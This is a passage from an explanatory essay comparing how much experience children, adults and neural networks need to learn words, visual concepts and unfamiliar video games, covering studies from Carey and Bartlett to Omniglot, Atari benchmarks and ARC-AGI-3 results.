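It's less clear that infants would do better with the same amount of experience. At 11.5 waking hours a day, 863 hours is 75 days, and a baby of that age doesn't understand words. The youngest infants who show signs of understanding them are about six months old and have been awake for about 2,100 hours. Even they look only a little longer at the picture that matches the word they hear. The comparison isn't exact, because the children in BabyView were older and heard speech suited to their age. But near-chance scores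 after 863 hours don't show that a network would fail with a whole childhood of video.

More hours of video still wouldn't capture everything a child learns from. A child also feels the weight of a cup and notices where a parent is pointing or looking. Huber and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which networks trained on both touch and sight were less affected by changes in viewpoint than networks trained on sight alone. Head-camera video includes some gestures, but a network has to learn on its own that they matter.

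### Choosing where to look

A child also chooses what to look at and pick up, whereas these networks get a fixed recording. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes this ability as part of what AI lacks, and proposes a design with one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has long compared small children to scientists who run experiments. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds tended to bang a toy that had appeared to pass through a wall and to drop one that had appeared to float.

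Choosing could help either by producing better data, which would benefit any learner, or by producing data that suit what this particular learner doesn't yet know.

Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, tested whether where toddlers look helps networks learn to recognise objects. They used existing head-camera videos of 38 toddlers playing with 24 toys, with eye-tracking data for each toddler. They trained networks on small patches of the video, then used a classifier with labelled examples to test how well the networks could tell the toys apart. Accuracy was 86 percent with patches centred on the toddler's gaze, 84 percent with patches from the middle of the frame and 74 percent with random patches. The middle of the frame also reflects the toddler's choice, since the camera turns with the head. Toddlers looked at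 toys in their hands for longer than adults did, which gave the network more views of one toy in a row. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, found that children's views of objects were more varied than adults' and that this variety helped in training image classifiers.

But the network in Yu and colleagues' experiment did not choose what it saw. Isolating the effect of choosing requires two learners that receive the same data, with only one controlling it. Richard Held and Alan Hein did this with kittens in 1963. One kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum, and its harness moved a small carriage that carried the second kitten in the same way. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the active ones learned to put out their paws as a surface approached. The others caught up after about two days of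 moving freely. Putting out a paw in this way requires an animal to coordinate sight with its own movements, so the result may not apply to recognising objects.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested the same idea in 2021 with pairs of networks that learned Atari video games. One network chose the moves, and both learned from the results. The passive network usually did much worse, apparently because it never acted on its own mistakes and so couldn't discover them. Networks, like brains, can therefore benefit from controlling the data they learn from.

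Nobody could raise a child on another child's recorded view, so experiments with children are much smaller. Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) waited for 16-month-olds to point at one of two objects, then showed them how to use either that object or the other one. The infants copied the action better when it involved the object they had pointed at. We can't infer from a few minutes of this how many fewer examples children need because they spend years choosing what to learn about.

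## Learning a new concept from one or a few examples

The infants who pointed at an object could copy its use after one demonstration. Psychologists often test this kind of learning with made-up words, shapes and symbols, so that nobody can know the answers in advance. They can then show a network the same examples and compare it directly with people. But participants still bring everything else they have learned, which strongly affects how many examples they need.

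### Hearing a word once

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) tried to teach small children that "chromium" was the name of a colour. An adult pointed to two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked a child for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". A child who knows "blue" can work out which tray to bring without having heard "chromium" before. Psychologists call this quick first guess at a word's meaning fast mapping. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) reports that many of the children made the right inference from one or two such requests, and roughly half remembered it about five weeks later.

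That summary overstates what the children learned. Fewer than one in ten of the three-year-olds seem to have linked "chromium" to olive green itself, and most children still hadn't got the meaning quite right after months of weekly exposure. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as learning a word. In Carey and Bartlett's example, a child learning "wolf" has to notice that it is an English word and a noun, that wolves are animals, and which animals the word covers. A child who hears "chromium" once and learns only that it names a colour has learned part of the word.

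Children also fast-map other kinds of word. In *Word learning in children* (1987), Heibeck and Markman contrasted new words for colours, shapes and textures with familiar ones, and even two-year-olds quickly narrowed down what the new words meant. But children rarely remember a fast-mapped word for as long as five minutes, according to *Why word learning is not fast* (Munro, Baker and colleagues, 2012).

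A child who hears a toy's name once may pick the right toy, then forget the name five minutes later. Most claims that children learn words from a single example are about that first guess, not lasting knowledge. The closest machine counterpart is in-context learning, where what is learned is also lost unless something stores it. Samuelson and McMurray argue in *What does it take to learn a word* that children build vocabulary through general learning processes and richly structured input, not through special knowledge about language. On that view, the first guess is only a small part of learning a word.

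### What three examples add

Suppose an adult points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "blick". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the adult then calls two more Dalmatians blicks, all three meanings still fit, so a learner who only rules out meanings that don't fit learns nothing new. People, however, infer that the word probably means Dalmatians, because it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians if the word meant any dog.

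Xu and Tenenbaum's theory turns this into a calculation. If the adult picks examples at random from everything the word covers, then

P(examples | meaning) = (1 / size)ⁿ

where size is the number of things the meaning covers and n is the number of examples. This is called the size principle. Suppose a child's world contains 10 Dalmatians among 100 dogs and 1,000 animals. Three Dalmatians in a row then have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if "blick" means Dalmatian, 1 in a million if it means dog, and 1 in a billion if it means animal.

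The learner multiplies these figures by how likely each meaning seemed beforehand, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. Children may expect a new noun to refer to a mid-level category such as dogs, so that meaning starts at 90 percent in the table.

| Examples of a "blick" | Dalmatians | Dogs | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| One Dalmatian | 36% | 64% | under 1% |
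| Two Dalmatians | 85% | 15% | under 1% |
| Three Dalmatians | 98% | 2% | under 1% |
| A Dalmatian, a poodle and a terrier | 0% | over 99% | under 1% |

Each further Dalmatian multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" against "dog" by ten, so three are enough to overturn a strong expectation that the word means "dog". The learner never needs to see an example of something the word doesn't apply to. Adults and children in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments behaved much like this, usually giving a word a narrow meaning after three examples from the same narrow category.

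A later study by John Spencer and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one after another rather than all at once. In 2018 Molly Lewis and Michael Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 people to find out why. They concluded that timing made little difference and that the effect depended on whether people had already done trials with a single example. People's guesses therefore also reflect what they think the experimenter is trying to tell them.

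The size principle makes good use of examples, but three are enough here only because the learner starts with just three sensible meanings. A learner who considered every possible set of the 1,000 animals equally likely would have 2^1,000 meanings to choose from. After seeing three Dalmatians, it would still give every other animal, whether another Dalmatian or a goldfish, about a 50 percent chance of being a blick.

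Some of that list comes from earlier learning. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four kinds of object, each with its own shape. After seven weeks, the children expected other new names to go with shape too, and they were learning object names outside the laboratory faster than untrained children. The few lessons acted as an outer loop within childhood, using very little data to improve the prior the children brought to later words.

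### Handwritten characters

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a similar kind of prior into a computer model. They also introduced Omniglot, a collection of drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In Omniglot's best-known test, a participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among drawings of 20 characters from the same alphabet.

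The 40 participants had an error rate of 4.5 percent, while guessing would give 95 percent. They could probably have done better, because they answered quickly and weren't paid for accuracy.

The model, called Bayesian Program Learning, treats a character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the pen strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and where the strokes join. Two people who follow the same program produce slightly different drawings, because their hands wobble and they write at different sizes. For a character with several images, the model calculates

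P(program) × product over the images of [P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)]

The first term is the prior, which is higher for programs with familiar movements and typical numbers of strokes. The other terms measure how easily someone following the program could have produced each image. Given one example, the model searches for a few programs that could have drawn it. It then tests how well each program would reproduce each of the 20 candidates, allowing for some wobble.

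Lake and colleagues trained their model on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, including recordings of the pen movements. Its error rate was 3.3 percent. Replacing the separate strokes with one continuous line raised this to 14.0 percent, about the same as an ordinary convolutional network's. Removing what the model had learned about how drawings of one character vary raised it to 11.0 percent.

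The model could also draw copies of a new character. Judges who saw nine human copies next to nine of the model's could tell which were which 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed other researchers' later results. Many had trained networks on thousands of small problems, each with one example per character. This outer loop of training prepared the networks for exactly this kind of test. One such network, the prototypical network, turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the candidate whose list is closest to the example's.

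| Learner | Errors after training on 30 alphabets | Errors after training on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Program-learning model | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | not given |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Prototypical network, with rotated characters | 6.0% | not given |
| Attentive comparison network, with rotated and distorted characters | 1.5% | not given |

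For the last two rows, researchers rotated each training character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each result as a new character, quadrupling the number of characters. The attentive comparison network then made fewer errors than people. Lake and colleagues object that most people know only one or a few alphabets, far fewer than the 30 in the training set even before the rotations. They consider the five-alphabet test closer to human experience. The networks did much worse on that test, while the program-learning model's performance hardly changed.

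Published error rates can look better than this because most researchers have used an easier version, in which the 20 characters come from different alphabets. The prototypical network's error rate on that version is 4.0 percent. According to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), the program-learning model still held the record on the original version among models that didn't use extra altered characters. The paper describes a network that beats both that record and people, also without using extra altered characters. The network's design includes a rule for comparing pairs of parts across two images, so this is another case in which a stronger prior reduced the data a network needed.

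Lake and colleagues challenged researchers to build a single model that could recognise characters, copy them, work out their strokes, and invent new ones, both within an alphabet and from scratch. As of 2019, no new model had attempted all five tasks.

### What adults bring to the test

An adult who takes the Omniglot test has spent decades reading, writing and drawing. Omniglot's training set has 20 drawings of each of 964 characters, or 19,280 in all. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, at five letters a word, sees that many letters in about 15 minutes. Most of those letters belong to one alphabet, so they are less varied, but people also know how a pen moves and what a carelessly drawn line looks like.

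The program-learning model also has this knowledge, because its designers built in pen strokes and joins and gave it recordings of pen movements. Most of the competing networks had only finished images. The model's results therefore show that a learner with a good prior for handwriting can match people, but they don't show that its method would learn faces or furniture as efficiently. Lake and colleagues acknowledge this. They think people never learn anything from scratch, and they want networks to start with whatever biases people have.

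A more even test uses objects that adults' experience doesn't cover, and gives the network some experience of its own.

### New objects and ready-made features

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, grouped 128 strange, computer-generated three-dimensional objects into 64 pairs. On each trial, a participant saw one object from a pair for a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys, and found out whether the answer was right. Every image showed the object at a new angle and size, against a new background. Seventy people took part.

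People could only guess on the first trial, and they got 50 percent right. They got 65 percent right on the second trial, 75 percent after four examples, and 87 percent by the hundredth trial, so even they never fully learned to tell some pairs apart.

For comparison, Lee and DiCarlo took convolutional networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and froze them. A frozen network turns each image into a list of numbers, x. A simple learner then gives each key a score by multiplying the numbers in x by a set of weights, w, and adding up the results. After each trial it changes the weights by the rule

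w ← w + βx

where β depends on whether the answer was right. Suppose the learner presses the left key and is right. It then becomes more likely to press that key for any image with a similar list. One example is therefore enough if the network gives similar lists to different views of an object, and different lists to the other object.

Lee and DiCarlo tested 2,408 combinations of network layer and learning rule. Many did as well as people or better by the last few trials, and the best averaged 88 percent over all 100 trials, compared with 82 percent for people. (Five individuals did better than that model, averaging 92 percent.) But every model did worse than people on the first five trials.

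In a second experiment, people and models saw only one image of each object before being tested on altered versions. People were nearly perfect when the object moved, turned within the picture, or appeared on a new background. The best models from the first experiment did worse than people when the image was blurred or noisy, or when the object changed size or had parts missing.

These results bear on whether people's advantage lies in the prior or the learning method. The choice of network and layer explained 99.8 percent of the variation in how closely the models matched people, while the choice among seven learning rules explained less than 0.1 percent. The match therefore depended almost entirely on what the network had already learned about images. But the seven rules were closely related, so a very different method might still have done better.

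The early gap may also come partly from what people already knew. In Huber and colleagues' study, networks trained on many more images than ImageNet contains handled noise much better. Better features might therefore narrow the gap without any change to the learning rule.

People also had practice that the models lacked. Lee and DiCarlo, in *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, an earlier version of the study, report that participants did four warm-up tasks and then a median of 61 of the 64 pairs, or about 6,100 trials. Participants could have learned which differences between these strange objects tend to matter, while the models started over with each pair. The researchers also set each model's learning rate to the highest stable value instead of searching for the best one. The early gap is real for these models, but it doesn't measure how much faster a person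 learns than the best possible learner with the same features.

### Children and a network with one label

Children have had less time to build up a prior. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught categories with names such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven. A category depended on the objects' size, shape or pattern. Each child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds each. For one, three or all six pairs, the researcher said which objects were modis. For the others, the researcher just said, "Look at these!" The child then had to pick out the modis among 12 new objects.

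Each child learned six categories, some from well-matched pairs and others from poorly matched ones. If the category "modi" depended on size, for example, a modi and a non-modi in a well-matched pair differed only in size. In a poorly matched pair, they also differed in other ways, such as colour. Qiu and Leong trained a convolutional network on the same kinds of pairs.

| Pairs | Category depends on | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
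|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Well matched | Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Well matched | Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Poorly matched | Size | 56% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Poorly matched | Shape | 79% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Poorly matched | Pattern | 81% | 72% | 82% | 93% |

Children learned shapes from a single labelled pair, while the network learned them poorly even when all six pairs had labels. The result was reversed for size. Each learner needed few examples for the categories its biases favoured, so neither was more efficient overall. Children's bias here was towards shape, the same bias that Smith and colleagues were able to strengthen with a few weeks of lessons.

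The children and the network learned and were scored under different conditions. For pairs without labels, the network still received a signal showing whether the two objects were of the same kind, which the children didn't. It also went through its examples 200 times. The children's scores, as the paper describes them, count only how many of the six modis a child picked, so a child who picked all 12 objects would get 100 percent. The network's score also counted its mistakes on the other six objects. The children's 144 short tasks were spread over 18 conditions, so each figure for them is based on about eight tasks. The contrast between shape and size is large enough to hold up despite most of these problems, but the smaller differences may not be.

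### The same 240 trials

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people and neural networks exactly the same number of trials. The 207 participants learned to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs' wings, antennae and body pattern each came in two versions, making eight possible bugs. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. For each participant, the researchers trained a small network from random weights on the same 240 trials in the same order.

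People and networks both learned the simple rule before the exceptions, and for a while both did worse than chance on the exceptions. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped both.

| Order of the bugs | People who learned the rule and the exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65% | 51% |
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions become rarer | 19% | 29% |

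The networks' speed is weak evidence that they learn as efficiently as people, because the researchers tuned them to match human performance. They chose the learning rate and the amount of internal noise that best reproduced human accuracy, and made the networks answer at random on 30 percent of trials. The networks also received each bug as three numbers, one for each feature, whereas a participant first had to look at the bugs and notice that the antennae differed.

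The experiment does show that a network starting from random weights can learn a rule with exceptions within 240 trials, about 30 for each bug, if it gets the right features. Networks in the experiment with rings of pictures received far more trials, but the network in the bug experiment had much less to learn because it was given three ready-made features.

A second experiment, with 1,027 people, changed the participants' prior. Before seeing the bugs, some practised on another set that they could sort by a single feature, and others on a set that required two features together. The first group was more inclined to stick with the simple rule. Gradually introducing the exceptions raised the share of people who learned everything from 42 to 79 percent in that group and from 51 to 73 percent in the other. Networks showed a similar pattern. A short period of earlier learning can therefore make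 a new concept harder to learn, so a comparison that treats adults' experience purely as an advantage is incomplete.

### New words and picture puzzles for pretrained models

A large language model has far more prior experience to draw on when it learns a new word than these small networks have when they learn about bugs. The GPT-3 paper includes a test in which the model is told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, and then uses the word correctly in a sentence. One definition is enough because the model has already learned every other word in it. Using a made-up word also guards against the answer having appeared in the training data, at least until later models are trained on the paper.

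Made-up words that stand for rules are harder. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni gave people 14 examples of an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People interpreted new combinations correctly about 81 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent at best for GPT-4. After training on many other invented languages, a small transformer did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. That training gave it a prior for this kind of puzzle that GPT-4 lacked, but the small transformer would have been useless for other tasks.

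Wentao Wang, Lake and colleagues took the same approach with ordinary English in 2025. They trained small models from scratch on about as much child-directed speech as a child hears. For each practice problem, they replaced a word with a placeholder in several sentences, and the model had to work out from the earlier sentences how to use the word in the next. The models became about as good at using new words from a few examples as a large language model trained on orders of magnitude more text. Ordinary pretraining evidently uses much more text than a model needs to learn to use new words from a few examples. The size of a network's training data is therefore weaker evidence of how much data it needs to learn words.

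Researchers often test visual concept learning with puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in the 1960s. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left that share a property and six on the right that don't, and the solver has to name the property. For example, the spirals on one side might turn clockwise and those on the other anticlockwise. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Antonia Wüst and colleagues gave 100 of these puzzles to models that handle both pictures and text. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved fewer than half. Models also often failed when the researchers told them the property and asked only which side a picture belonged to.

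Solutions to Bongard's puzzles have been on the web for years, so a model could solve some of them from memory. Its failures are therefore more informative than its successes. *Bongard-OpenWorld* uses new puzzles made from photographs to avoid this problem. People got 91 percent right, and the best model got 64 percent.

Both sets of results come from models that are now at least a year and a half old, and newer models have improved quickly at picture puzzles. But the failures with known properties help explain what was missing. A model that can't detect which way a spiral turns won't learn the concept from 12 pictures, or from 1,200, unless its features also change. In Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, where the features were good, a frozen network with a one-line learning rule needed only a few more examples than an adult. Pretrained models therefore seem to learn concepts at close to human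 rates when their training has already made the relevant differences easy to detect. Training has done this for many words and ordinary objects, but people did better on unfamiliar rules and spatial relations in these experiments.

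## Learning an unfamiliar game

In the tests with new words and shapes, the experimenter chose the examples, but someone learning an unfamiliar video game has to produce them by playing. A computer can count every key press, which makes it easy to measure how much experience a person or a program needed. Researchers can also repaint a game so that it looks different but works the same way, which prevents adults from using much of what they know about it.

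Before evolution and childhood are counted, the gap in experience is as striking for games as it is for words. A person can become competitive at StarCraft II in under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on about 18 years' worth of human games, then played 13,300 years' worth against versions of itself to reach the game's top league.

The gap is also large for much simpler games. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study led by Tsividis, *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), in which people played old Atari games competently within a few minutes, or after a handful of attempts, and could cope with changes to the game board. Neural networks needed tens or hundreds of hours of standard reinforcement learning to reach that level. People learn even faster if they first read the instructions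 or watch an experienced player.

### Hiding what players know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much players depend on what they already know (*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, 2018). They built a game in which a character has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and angry pink creatures. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same layout and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version.

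| What players couldn't rely on | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 1.8 minutes | 3 |
| Ladders work in the usual way | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Things look like what they are (a key, a spike) | 4.3 minutes | 11 |
| Platforms and ladders stand out from empty space | 4.7 minutes | 11 |
| Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 minutes | 15 |
| Objects stand out from the background | 7.7 minutes | 20 |
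| All the visual cues above together | 20 minutes | 40 |

Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what they were, so the more general assumption, that the game contains objects, was the more useful one. Knowing what the objects were still mattered. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of 120 players did when the key and the door were plain coloured blocks.

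The 20-minute average is probably too low, because many players gave up on that version and nobody could play for more than half an hour. Those players could still use some of what they knew, because things fell downwards and the left arrow moved the character left. (Turning the whole game on its side and reversing the controls each raised the time to about 3 minutes.) They also knew that a game has a goal and that the screen shows a place one can move around in. Dubey and colleagues made another version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They could barely finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

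The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning programs of the time, so the researchers compared people with a program on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 inputs to finish it, or 6,500 when it had been repainted. The program, which had a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million either way. Repainting cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. When the researchers hid one kind of cue at a time, only hiding visual similarity affected the program, nearly doubling the inputs it needed. The program's convolutional network is built to treat the same pattern the same way wherever it appears.

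If hiding all the cues slowed people elevenfold in the smaller game too, they would still need less than a hundredth as many inputs as the program. That might be because of the knowledge they had left or because they have a better learning method, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The same knowledge can also mislead players. In another small game with a robot and a princess, people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes hidden in what looked like empty space.

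### Giving a program the knowledge

Tsividis and colleagues did the reverse and built such knowledge into a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects, that objects of the same colour behave alike, and that some objects move on their own or chase others. It also assumes that contact between two objects can have 14 kinds of effect, such as one pushing or destroying the other, and that the player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

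EMPA then has to work out which game it is playing, out of all those that fit these assumptions. With ten kinds of object, there are over 3.6 × 10^37 possibilities, but 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to single one out. If all 14 outcomes of a collision are equally likely, seeing one gives as much information as nearly four such answers. EMPA favours the games that best explain what has happened so far, much as Xu and Tenenbaum's learner weighs the possible meanings of a new word. It uses its best current guess to plan several moves ahead, at first to bring together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, and later to win.

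The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, so neither people nor programs could recognise a key by its shape. The researchers measured learning efficiency by

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. A player who completes only two levels in 250,000 steps scores about 1,600 times less.

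EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. DDQN, a well-known deep reinforcement learning program, was over 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and over 1,000 times less efficient in 45. Part of that gap comes from how such programs explore. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, when DDQN was still choosing actions at random.

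EMPA isn't a neural network, so sceptics say it is no evidence about the gap between people and networks. Others reply that EMPA combines familiar methods with the right knowledge and learns as fast as people do. People might therefore learn quickly because of what they already know, not because they learn in an unusual way. That would also explain why they slow down so much when Dubey and colleagues hide the cues.

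The second argument is sound, but EMPA had unusually suitable knowledge. It described possible games in the language the researchers had used to write the games it played, and it received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well, and whether a machine could acquire such knowledge from experience. EMPA also needed a good way to use its knowledge, since it failed at many of the games when they replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves. So EMPA shows that human speed in simple games doesn't require an unknown learning method, but it doesn't show that a neural network could learn as quickly.

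### Two hours of Atari from random weights

Neural networks now learn much faster than they used to, even without such knowledge. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a network on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark. The network starts learning each game with random weights and can make 100,000 decisions, or about two hours of play.

EfficientZero V2 learns quickly because it plans inside a model of the game that it learns as it plays. One part of the network turns the screen into a list of numbers, the state. A second part takes a state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and any points scored. A third suggests promising moves, and a fourth estimates the value of a state, meaning how many points are likely to follow from it. To choose a move, the program imagines several sequences and scores each one by

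r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴV

where the r's are the predicted points at each of H imagined steps, V is the estimated value of the last imagined state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count less. Suppose γ is 0.99, and in a bat-and-ball game the program imagines moving left, hitting the ball and scoring a point on the third step. If the value after that is 10, the sequence is worth 0.98 + 9.70, or about 10.7. If moving right scores nothing and leads to a state with a value of 2, it is worth only 1.9, so the program moves left.

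In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Sutskever described it, a long attempt yields a single score. A learned model of the game can be trained on every step by comparing each screen it predicts with the real one. EfficientZero V2 also uses its latest model to reanalyze old games and work out what it should have done, so it can learn from the same play several times.

On a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1, the program's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, though the individual scores in the paper give 2.68 and 1.23. The mean overstates its typical performance because five games account for about two thirds of the total. In Breakout, for example, the program scored 400 against the human's 30. It did better than the human in 15 of the 26 games.

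If the human scores follow DeepMind's original 2015 comparison, they come from a professional games tester who practiced each game for about two hours. The tester had also spent a lifetime seeing objects move and playing other games. A network that starts from random weights can therefore match a person in over half of these games after about as much practice on the game itself.

Scores from the same amount of play depended greatly on the method. SimPLe, a 2019 program that also learned a model of each game, had a mean of only 0.44. BBF, a 2023 program, improved on that without planning in a learned model. It reached a mean of 2.25 with a larger network and more repeated training on old games, though its median was lower, at 0.92.

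In several of the 11 games that EfficientZero V2 lost, rewards are rare and depend on a long series of moves. In Private Eye, a detective has to find stolen goods and return them, and the program scored about 100 points against the human's 70,000. In Freeway, a chicken scores only by crossing a busy road. The human got it across about 30 times per game and the program never did. A person who sees a chicken beside a road can guess what to do, but a program that has never scored has no points to learn from. Rare rewards can't explain every loss, however. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player scores almost continuously, and the program still got only about a third as many points as the human.

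A learned model should also help a player switch goals. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) illustrates this with the Atari game Frostbite. A competent player given a goal other than maximizing the score could probably adjust with little or no new practice, because the rules haven't changed. A network that has learned only which moves earn points would need retraining.

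A program can practise in a learned model of a game instead of the game itself. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained a program called Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft, and it then practised only inside its own model of the game. Mining diamonds takes thousands of correct moves, and Dreamer 4 did it in only a small share of its attempts in the real game.

### Whether imagined play counts

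Byrnes objects to counting only real play. His example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing tens of millions of games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the tens of millions of games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. A person who replays a chess game in their head has to stop paying attention to something else, so for people, imagined play takes time that could have gone into real experience.

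Counting imagined states makes a considerable difference for EfficientZero V2. In tests on simulated robots, the program generated 32 imagined states for each decision. At that rate, 100,000 decisions in an Atari game would involve 3.2 million imagined states, not counting those generated when the program revisits old games.

The right count depends on the question. An engineer who wants a robot to learn without breaking many cups cares about real attempts, since only those can break cups. Byrnes's point matters for whether the program learns in a way comparable to a brain. People do rehearse, and *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* suggests that they do some of this while dreaming or resting. Rats' brains replay routes the animals have run, at many times the original speed. Nobody knows how much unconscious rehearsal a person does in two hours at a game, but Byrnes finds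 it implausible that this gives people orders of magnitude more experience than they get from the world.

The imagined states shouldn't count as examples because, like a BabyLM's repeated passes through its text, they add computation but no new information. Byrnes's objection is best read as a warning that a program can learn from as few examples as a person by doing much more computation on each one.

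### New games for pretrained models

The ARC Prize Foundation created ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently pretrained models learn games they haven't seen. It consists of 135 small games, each with at least six levels, on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player controls the game with a few keys and sometimes a pointer, but gets no instructions. The design rules in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) allow games to draw on ideas about objects, geometry, simple physics and things that pursue goals, but exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". For people, these games are like the version of Dubey and colleagues' game in which keys and spikes were plain blocks but still stood out as objects.

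The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level that a model completes, its score is

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets 1 percent. An overall score of 63 percent could mean that the model completed every level with about 26 percent more actions than the person, or that it matched the person on most levels and failed the rest. Most people would also score below 100 percent, since the comparison is with one of the better players.

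Models improved on this test very quickly.

| Model | When (2026) | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official | 0.50% (revised) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Official, with the model's own notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | With OpenAI's tools for managing memory | 99.9% |

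At the launch in March, The Decoder reported 0.37 percent for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 0.25 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The ARC Prize Foundation revised that second score to 0.50 percent in April. Both scores for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other companies' models.

The set-up matters so much because a model can't use what it has forgotten. In the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the model could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier play. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol now completed all six. (Since OpenAI calls the overall gain a tripling,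 its own starting point must have been about 13 percent, not 7.8.)

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's co-creator, accepts general settings available to every user but not software tailored to the test. This distinction seems sensible. Human players remember their earlier moves, so a test that wipes a model's memory after each move measures something other than how fast it learns. Tailored software, however, can contain the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent with software written for one known game, but the same approach scored zero on an unfamiliar game.

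### What a high score says about learning speed

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates using few actions with learning efficiently. The two are closely related, but a model can write pages of reasoning before each action without losing points, so Byrnes's objection to imagined play applies here too. Also, a player who understands the rules perfectly can waste actions by taking a long route.

A larger uncertainty is how much a model had practised on similar games. ARC-AGI-3 was the third in a series, and its designers believe that companies' models had trained, intentionally or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful attempts, millions of times. As evidence of such training, the designers cite Google's Gemini 3. They gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet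 in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers represent in the original puzzles.

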